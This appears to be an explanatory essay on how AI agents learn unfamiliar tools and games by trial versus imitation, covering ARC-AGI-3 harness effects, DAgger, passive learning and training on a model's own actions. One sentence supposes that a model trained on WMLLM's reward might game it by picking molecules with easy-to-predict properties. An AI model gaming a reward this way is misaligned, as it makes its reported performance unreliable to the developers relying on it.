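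Chinchilla could solve the test game when the worked games included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and it was most reliable with both. Without either, it failed to generalise to the third feature, texture. The expert in the worked games always tested colour, shape and texture, even after finding the answer. When the researchers used an expert that stopped testing once it succeeded, Chinchilla did drastically worse on games where texture counted. None of the worked games then included a test of texture, or more than one failed test. Forum posts may have a similar gap, since people often report the fix that worked and leave out their failed attempts.

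Young children can also fail to test a prediction by acting on it. *Just Do It?* (Bonawitz et al., 2010) found that two-year-olds who had watched one event reliably lead to another learned to expect the second, but unlike children nearing four, they did not spontaneously start the first to make the second happen. The two-year-olds succeeded if they had seen a person start the first event, if one object touched the other, or if the experimenter described the events in causal language. The comparison with Chinchilla is loose, because the toddlers had to think of acting, while Chinchilla chose from a list of actions. But in both cases, a description of causes helped the learner use what it had observed.

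Lampinen and colleagues warn that their systems were small and had no feedback loops, and that the networks had exactly the right inputs and outputs for the task. There were also few possible experiments, whereas an agent on a server would have to decide which of thousands of settings to vary. The researchers don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models that also train on their own actions to develop more robust strategies.

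### Revising a manual by trying the tool

A poorly documented tool gives a model a practical chance to experiment. *From Exploration to Mastery* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called DRAFT, in which a language model improves a tool's documentation by using the tool. The model invents a request that a user might make, calls the tool and reads the reply. It then compares the reply with the documentation, suggests corrections, rewrites the text and proposes what to try next. Each new request must differ enough from earlier ones, and the process stops after five rounds or when a rewrite changes little.

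Trials can reveal rules that the documentation omits, such as a limit on the values a tool accepts. They can also reveal that a description is wrong, as when one tool in the study returned only the message "I'm a teapot."

The table shows results on tasks that use a film database. A model succeeded if its calls included the right tools in the right order.

| Model | Original documentation | Rewritten without trials | Rewritten after trials |
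|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 79% | 88% |
| Llama-3-70B | 72% | 76% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 56% | 62% |

Clearer writing accounts for some of the gain, since rewriting the documentation without trials also helped. The rest may not come entirely from the trials, because ChatGPT rewrote the documentation without trials and GPT-4o rewrote it with them. On a harder set of tasks with many kinds of tools, GPT-4o scored 37% with the original documentation, and 45% and 51% with the two rewritten versions.

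On music tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 28% to 70% with the revised documentation. But it reached 65% with the original documentation when it could go back and try other sequences of calls, so trials during the task may give much of the same benefit.

GPT-4o's trials produced documentation that also helped the other two models, so the trials yielded information mostly about the tools rather than about GPT-4o. Another model that reads this documentation is again learning from a third-person record, and it still has to check whether its own account has the same access.

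Performance rose over the first few rounds of trials and then fell, which Qu and colleagues attribute to redundant information. When they made GPT-4o complete all five rounds for every tool, its score on the film tasks dropped from 88% to 80%.

Other researchers have built on DRAFT. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) uses it in the design of a search system to keep documentation current as tools change. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) describes ToolMaster, which trains a model to try tools before starting a task. A stronger model first produces examples of testing tools and correcting mistakes, and the weaker model learns to imitate them. This is close to what Lampinen and colleagues proposed, except that a language model replaces the expert program.

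### Games without instructions

Even poor documentation gives a model something to start from. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, removed this help in a set of games with no explanation of the controls, rules or aim. In the games described in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, depending on the game. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player can't rely on knowledge of them.

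The first level of each game is easy enough to teach the basic controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. They told the models only that they were playing a game and that the goal was to win.

The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the player took:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²,

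where a is the player's number of actions and h is roughly the median for the people who completed that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more. The overall score is therefore not a success rate. A model could score about 63% by completing every level with 26% more actions than people needed, or by completing fewer levels more efficiently.

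ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten people finished every level on their first encounter. An ordinary player would not finish all of the games. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In a preview competition the previous summer, a small network had scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It had learned through reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture. The scores aren't directly comparable because the games were different. Still, language models seemed to have little ability to learn an unfamiliar game by playing it.

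That changed within six months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, beating GPT-5.6 Sol's previous record of 7.8%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness.

Some of the improvement might come from practice on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, although The Decoder notes this doesn't show that the company trained it on the actual tasks. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. It could only have known them from training, so its success there didn't come from trying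 things. On another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8.

ARC Prize tries to limit this problem by scoring models on hidden games that differ from the public ones, which are easier to prepare for. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent that tests its own model of each game and uses it to plan. The agent's self-reported score on the public games, from July, is 100%. Before making another move, a second entry's agent must check each proposed rule against everything that has happened so far. These are sensible ways to learn from a few trials, but ARC Prize also published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

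### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was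 testing its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra show a similar effect.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW had earlier compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the article warns against this because Sol got its score with the Standard harness.

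A harness can also help by supplying knowledge of the games. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of a fourth game from 0% to 97.1%, but the model scored 0% on another with or without it. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of its format. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them clearly. The adapter's settings are of this kind, so Astra's 99.9% is good evidence that it can learn these games when it can remember its own reasoning.

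### Do models adjust to surprise?

Astra finished nearly all the games, which it could hardly have done if Sutton were right that language models don't adjust to unexpected results. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Astra also made explicit predictions and corrections in a test where ARC Prize gave it a harness that let it run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is the kind of checking that Sutton said was missing, though it took place within a single session.

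The games made such checking unusually easy. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, and nothing changes until the player acts, so a failed prediction must come from a misunderstanding of the game. On a working server, a command may cause a fault hours later, or a colleague may have changed a setting in the meantime. Models have been less dependable under such conditions. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the agents with outdated experience often overlooked a changed interface, and GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its confidence after failing at paid programming tasks.

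Astra's result also gives only limited support for imitation, because developers now usually train models on the models' own attempts as well as on human text, and ARC-AGI-3 can't separate the effects of the two. The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues do separate them, but only in settings with five variables or three features. Together, these results suggest that current models can learn an unfamiliar setting by trying things, and that imitation can teach a simple form of this skill. They don't establish that imitation alone could produce an agent like Astra.

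### Keeping what a session has taught

Sutton is right that this learning is temporary. A model with fixed weights starts each session without anything it discovered in earlier ones, unless the harness has stored it. The low scores with the official harness show that a model can lose much of what it has learned even between moves.

A model can keep some of what it learns by trying things in written notes. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned three games without being told the rules. After every five games, it revised a written set of rules based on what had happened. It also kept a strategy guide, and used both in later games. Its success rate reached 54% at Minesweeper, 84% at the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 97% at crossing a frozen lake. In Minesweeper, a version that wrote no rules hardly improved.

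The model's success can't be attributed to the notes alone, because Wang and colleagues also trained its weights on the results of its games. This training also limits what we can conclude from the model's lead over an untrained agent that had the true rules of Minesweeper and won 26% of the time.

An agent's stored notes can become wrong if a service changes after the agent writes them. The agent should also record when it ran each test and which account it used, so that it can tell when to test again.

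### When a trial costs too much

In ARC-AGI-3, a player can restart a level after a mistake, and some games let it undo the last move. The foundation argues that counting actions also measures how well a player avoids risk, because fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards. But a harmless action and a ruinous one add the same amount to the count. An agent that learned from one experiment that it couldn't restart a service would look very efficient by this measure, even if the experiment caused an outage.

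Suppose that a trial has probability p of causing a loss H, and that knowing the result would save an amount V on each of N later occasions. On a simple accounting, the trial is worthwhile only if

NV > pH.

If a trial has a 10% chance of causing a loss 1,000 times the saving from each use of its result, the agent would have to use the result more than 100 times to justify the trial. If it forgets the result at the end of the session, only the uses within that session count. Poor memory therefore makes risky trials harder to justify and also makes the agent repeat them.

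If a trial might cause an unacceptable loss, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's data, it isn't justified, however often the agent would use the result. The agent can still look for a safer test, such as trying the command on a copy of the system. Engineers often write about doing this before making a change, so a model could learn the strategy from their records. A test on a copy of the server, with the same restricted account, would show whether the agent can start a service after stopping it, but not whether a colleague will approve the agent's code change, because that decision doesn't depend on the server.

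## What does training on the model's own actions add?

When an agent tests a command on a copy of a server, it gets a record of what happened under its own account and harness. Developers can collect thousands of these records and train the agent on them before release. The agent then keeps what it learned in its weights, so it doesn't have to repeat the tests in every session. But building the copies and running the machines costs money, and many records of other people's actions already exist. Collecting the agent's own records is therefore worth the cost only if the agent can learn something from them that it can't learn from the existing ones.

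### How one mistake leads to others

Experts rarely get into the situations that a learner's mistakes create. Suppose developers train an agent on recordings of skilled administrators, and the agent then stops the wrong service. If none of the administrators did that, the agent has no example of what to do next, so it is more likely to make a second mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast such errors can build up. Suppose that a learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits. Over a task of T steps, its expected cost is at most

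J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J(π) is the learner's total cost, J(π*) is the expert's, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Some tasks come close to this limit, so doubling a task's length can quadruple the extra cost.

A simple example shows where the square comes from. Suppose that a learner has a 1% chance of leaving the expert's path at each step, and that once it has left, it gets every remaining step wrong. It will be wrong at step t if it has made a mistake at or before that step, so the expected number of wrong steps is

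Σ_t [1 − 0.99^t],

summed from the first step to the last. This comes to 0.5 wrong steps in a 10-step task, 2 in a 20-step task and 37 in a 100-step task. A learner that recovered immediately from each mistake would expect only 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' algorithm, the learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then acts for itself while the expert says what she would have done at each point. The developers add her answers to the earlier examples, retrain the learner on all of them and repeat. With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the learner's error rate in situations it reached itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

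Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floated in space, so a badly steered kart fell off. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learner had to copy it from the image on the screen. Showing the learner more of the person's laps didn't reduce its falls, because most of the laps were alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the learner almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after 15.

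In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A learner trained only on the expert's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. DAgger's later rounds included those positions, which taught the learner how to get free.

Something similar can happen when a system continues its own text. Ross and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its prediction of the previous letter as an input. It got 83.6% of letters right when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when trained with its own predictions. The difference was small, but the previous letter was only a small part of the program's input, whereas a language model's own earlier words and commands can make up most of its context.

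The benefit of DAgger depends on u. If the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the learner's performance gap with the expert grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. But if an agent stops a service that its account can't start, even an expert using that account couldn't undo the mistake. Then u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

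Plain imitation may also work better than these results suggest. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitation with logarithmic loss, which developers also use to pretrain language models. This loss penalises a learner by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action. They proved that when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the number of demonstrations a learner needs can grow in proportion to the task's length rather than its square. They also proved that an expert's corrections can't improve on this in general without further assumptions about the rules the learner might adopt. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's didn't grow with the length of the task.

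Foster and colleagues' main result assumes that the learner can exactly represent how the expert chooses actions. An agent can't do this if the expert relied on logs the agent can't see. The result also assumes that the demonstrations come from the environment where the learner will act, whereas forum posts describe other people's servers. Foster and colleagues think that online corrections probably do help in practice, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain why. So drift isn't inevitable, but an agent that learns from ordinary text has little protection against it.

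### Learning from another agent's exact experience

The kart learner had only an expert's successful laps. It might have done better with a full record of somebody learning the game, including every mistake and what followed. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tested this idea with pairs of neural networks on 57 Atari games. One network, the active learner, played the game, and both trained on the records of its play in the same order. The other, the passive learner, played only when the researchers measured its performance, and it never trained on records of that play.

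The two networks had the same design but different starting weights. The records were good enough for the active learner to learn from, but the passive learner generally did much worse.

Each network estimated the value of every possible move and chose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the passive learner overestimates a move that the active learner rarely makes. It will choose that move when it plays, but the records contain few examples of the move that could correct its estimate. If the active learner made the same error, it would try the move, get a poor result and lower its estimate. After 100 million training steps, the two networks preferred different moves in more than 75% of situations, on average across the games.

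Ostrovski and colleagues then removed the difference in starting weights. They trained a network, copied it, and had the original keep playing without further training while the copy trained on the original's games. Although the copy started out identical to the original, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

The gap narrowed substantially when 10–20% of the passive learner's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did. The gap also narrowed when the active learner made more random moves, because the records then included the results of moves it would otherwise have avoided. This suggests that a learner's own actions are useful partly because they test the moves it is inclined to make. Someone else's actions can do the same if they include those moves.

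The experiment's design comes from a 1963 study by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who linked two kittens so that one controlled the movements of both and both saw the same things. Only the kitten in control developed adequate vision. The comparison with the networks is loose, because the passive network's records included the action that led to each new picture, whereas the passive kitten had not chosen the movements that changed its view. A language model that reads another agent's command log is more like the passive network than the passive kitten, because the log also records the actions.

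The networks are also limited as evidence about language models, because they began with no knowledge of the games and learned to estimate values. A passive learner that only copied the active learner's usual moves would have had less reason to try a rare one. But the study shows that a learner with a complete record of somebody else's actions, in exactly the right setting, can still be badly wrong about what it would do differently.

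### Showing a language model what its alternatives would have done

Language models start with a good deal of general knowledge, so they might need less practice than an Atari network. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a way to add data from a model's own actions to its training without scoring its attempts. Many real services give no reliable score. For example, a website may accept a form without indicating whether the agent filled in each field correctly.

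The researchers first split each expert demonstration into pairs of a state s and the expert's action a. At each state, the model proposes several other actions, and the researchers carry out each one and record the state s′ that follows. In a test with simulated shop customers, for instance, a model tried to look up a customer with a function called "find_user_id_by_name_and_zip". The system returned an error saying that no such action existed, because the function's real name had no "and" in it. The guess was sensible, but general knowledge about customer databases would not have shown that it was wrong.

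Zhang and colleagues used these records in two ways. In the first, implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the state that follows each action by minimising

L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a).

Here p is the probability the model gives to the text of the new state. The same model then trains on the expert's actions in the usual way, so that what it learned about consequences can influence what it does.

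In the second method, self-reflection, the model is given the outcomes of the expert's action and of its own alternatives, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It is then trained to produce both the explanation and the expert's action from the state alone. In an example from an online shop, the expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt, and one alternative is a $30 red shirt. The explanation is that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget, and the model can apply the same reasoning to other purchases.

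The researchers tried both methods with three small models on eight tests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The figures are success rates, except for SearchQA, where they are F1 scores, which measure the accuracy of the answers.

| Test | No task training | Imitation only | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
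| ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (programming tools) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (research questions) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

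World modelling and self-reflection both beat plain imitation on every test with all three models, although some of the gains were under one point. World modelling did well where an action's results were predictable, as in the online shop. Self-reflection helped most where the agent had to satisfy several constraints at once, as in trip planning.

Most of the improvement came from imitating the actions of people and other programs. On WebShop, imitation accounted for 47.3 of the final 58.6 points, and on ALFWorld for 55.5 of the 60.9 points that Llama gained. But the demonstrations differed from ordinary third-person records. Those for WebShop, for example, came from people using the same shop, pages and buttons that the agent would use. Before training on them, Llama had been trained on an enormous amount of text, yet it completed none of the shopping tasks.

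That zero probably understates how much text can teach about shopping, since Llama may not have known how to write its actions in the format the test required. The much larger GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 24% and 36% of the WebShop tasks without any demonstrations. Even so, small models learned far more from records made in the test's interface than from general text.

The added data didn't always come from actions the model chose, either. For world modelling in ALFWorld, the researchers picked alternatives at random from the allowed actions. On TravelPlanner they carried out every valid action at each state, and on WebShop they mixed random actions with the model's proposals. The gains on these tests therefore show that it helps to see what different actions do in the interface, but not that the model had to choose the actions itself. This fits the finding that random play by the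 active Atari learner helped the passive one.

### Did the outcomes matter?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the explanations helped only by giving the model more reasoning to learn from. They had a model explain the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their outcomes. Training on these explanations lowered Llama's score from 47.3% to 25.0% on WebShop and from 80.5% to 74.2% on ALFWorld. The researchers suggest that some of the explanations contained invented facts. Because the control removed both the alternatives and their outcomes, we can't tell from it which mattered more.

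The researchers also trained Llama to prefer the expert's action to each alternative, without showing it what the actions led to. It scored 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld, better than imitation but worse than either method that used the outcomes. This comparison is limited evidence because the preference training was unstable. These are the best scores it reached before it collapsed, and a more stable version might have done better.

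Own-action data can also replace some of the demonstrations. On WebShop, Llama did better with either method and an eighth of the demonstrations than it did by imitating all of them. On ALFWorld, it needed half of the demonstrations to do this. This could save a lot of work, because a program can try alternatives automatically, while people have to produce demonstrations one at a time. For world modelling on WebShop, the researchers turned 15,464 recorded steps into 122,954 examples.

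However, the alternatives all start from states that the expert visited, and the model sees only the immediate result of each. Suppose an expert reads the logs and restarts a service. In place of the restart, the model might propose stopping the service, and would learn that it had stopped. The model wouldn't go on to try starting the service and find that its account doesn't have permission. DAgger would let the model continue into that situation, but requires an expert who can advise it there.

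### Adding a score

Reinforcement learning also lets the model continue past its mistakes, and it needs a score in place of the expert. Zhang and colleagues added it on three tests where a program could check the result. They used GRPO, a common algorithm in which a model attempts the same task several times and learns from the differences between its attempts. The weight given to attempt i is roughly

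A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ,

where R_i is the attempt's score, μ is the average score of the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The next table shows Llama-3.1-8B's success rates before and after this training.

| Earlier training | WebShop, before | WebShop, after | ALFWorld, before | ALFWorld, after |
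|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on these tasks | 0.0% | 0.8% | 25.0% | 83.6% |
| Imitation | 47.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 93.8% |
| Imitation and world modelling | 58.6% | 91.4% | 85.9% | 97.7% |
| Imitation and self-reflection | 58.2% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 98.5% |

Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning taught Llama almost nothing about shopping. If all the attempts in a group fail and get the same score, every R_i equals μ and the model has nothing to learn from, so a model that never succeeds can stay stuck. Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded in 0.8% of the shopping tasks before training, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 64.8%. Llama also did well without demonstrations on ALFWorld, where it had started at 25%. Models may therefore need only a few early successes, which can come from demonstrations or, in some cases, from what they already know.

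Training on the model's own actions appears to add much more once scored attempts are included. After imitation, world modelling and reinforcement learning raised Llama's WebShop score by another 44 points, nearly as much as imitation had. But Llama could hardly have made this gain without the demonstrations. This is close to Patel's view that imitation gives a model first guesses that experience can build on. The size of the gain also supports Sutton's claim that imitation leaves out much of what an agent needs to learn.

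An earlier result showed that it matters whose mistakes a model learns from. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SCoRe, a method for teaching language models to correct their own answers. Fine-tuning on recorded corrections often failed, partly because the recorded mistakes differed from those the trained model later made. SCoRe used reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts by the model itself. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 11 percentage points lower on its second attempt at mathematics problems than on its first, and afterwards it scored about 4 points higher. The model is now old, but its difficulty with recorded corrections resembles the kart learner's difficulty with an expert's laps.

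A score can also reward a model for foreseeing the result. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, trained a language model to design molecules and to predict each molecule's properties before a program measured them. The reward for each step was

r = (1 − α) × quality + α × (1 − prediction error),

where α sets how much the prediction counts. A wrong forecast therefore lowers the reward and affects the weights, which is the kind of lasting adjustment that Sutton found missing in language models. The best molecules it found scored 4.39 on average, compared with 4.21 for the strongest competing method, but the two results varied enough between runs that their ranges overlap. A model might also earn some of this reward by choosing molecules whose properties are easy to predict.

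### Does "trained only on text" still describe leading models?

Reinforcement learning for leading models increasingly involves tools. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model how and when to use tools. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model interacted with real and simulated environments. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 describes more than 1,800 artificial environments built for such training.

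Leading models still learn almost entirely from text, but some of that text is the output of commands they ran, so calling them "trained only on text" is misleading. An experiment on a model that has only been pretrained therefore can't show what a leading model knows about the effects of its actions.

It is harder to establish how much of this practice models get, or with which tools, because developers rarely publish a full account. Zhang and colleagues still describe most language agents as trained by imitation. They consider reinforcement learning for such agents immature, because most real environments lack reliable simulators and a standard way to reset after each attempt. This is compatible with the companies' reports, since a large developer can afford to build thousands of environments, while a firm that adapts a small model to its own software may have only some recorded sessions.

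The need for a score probably also affects what models practise. A program can easily check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a colleague found an email tactless. We therefore expect models to have more experience with terminals and programming tools than with the people who deal with the results.

Even a model's records of its own actions can come from a setting unlike its current one. If it practised with full permissions on disposable machines and now works through a restricted account, its experience is that of an agent with different access. Records from early in training also come from a model with different weights from the released one.

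### Does practice carry over to new tools?

Zhang and colleagues tested their models on tasks that differed from those in training. On the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.3% after imitation, 72.7% with self-reflection and 78.1% with world modelling. World modelling added nearly 15 points, compared with about five on familiar tasks. The other two models also improved, but by less. On unfamiliar research questions, all three models did somewhat better with either method than with imitation.

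These tests changed the task more than the tools. BFCLv3 comes closer to testing how an agent handles new tools, because in one version the function the agent needs is missing at first. The agent has to recognise that none of its tools can do the task, then use the needed function once it becomes available.

| Model | No task training | Imitation only | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
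|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

All the scores are low, so a few tasks could account for some of the differences. But Llama-3.1-8B did worse after every kind of training than before it. The training tasks may explain this, because they all came from a version of the test in which the agent had every function it needed. Such tasks don't teach a model that it should sometimes call no function. Similarly, an agent that always had permission to restart services during training might learn to expect restarts to work.

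Other results suggest that practice only partly carries over. Training on recorded sessions helped the Qwen-AgentWorld team's agent predict replies to its own commands, and Ko and colleagues' model kept some of its lead on tasks it hadn't trained on. But outdated experience misled agents in Xu and colleagues' tests. That experience was in the agents' context, where a harness could delete it more easily than a developer could remove a habit from a model's weights.

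Whether practice helps a model use a new tool may depend on what the model learned from the practice. The exact name of a customer lookup function is useless in another company's system, but the habit of reading the list of functions before guessing a name could help anywhere. Ordinary training rewards both. If the same function names work in every practice task, a model that has memorised them gains nothing by checking the list.

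Developers could make checking worthwhile by varying the environment during training. In some runs the agent's account could be allowed to restart services, and in others only to stop them. Developers could also sometimes rename commands or remove a tool that the task requires. An agent that assumed it had full permissions would then fail in some runs, while one that checked first could succeed whenever the task was possible. To find out whether the agent had learned to check, developers would have to test it on a system whose commands and permissions it had not seen in training.
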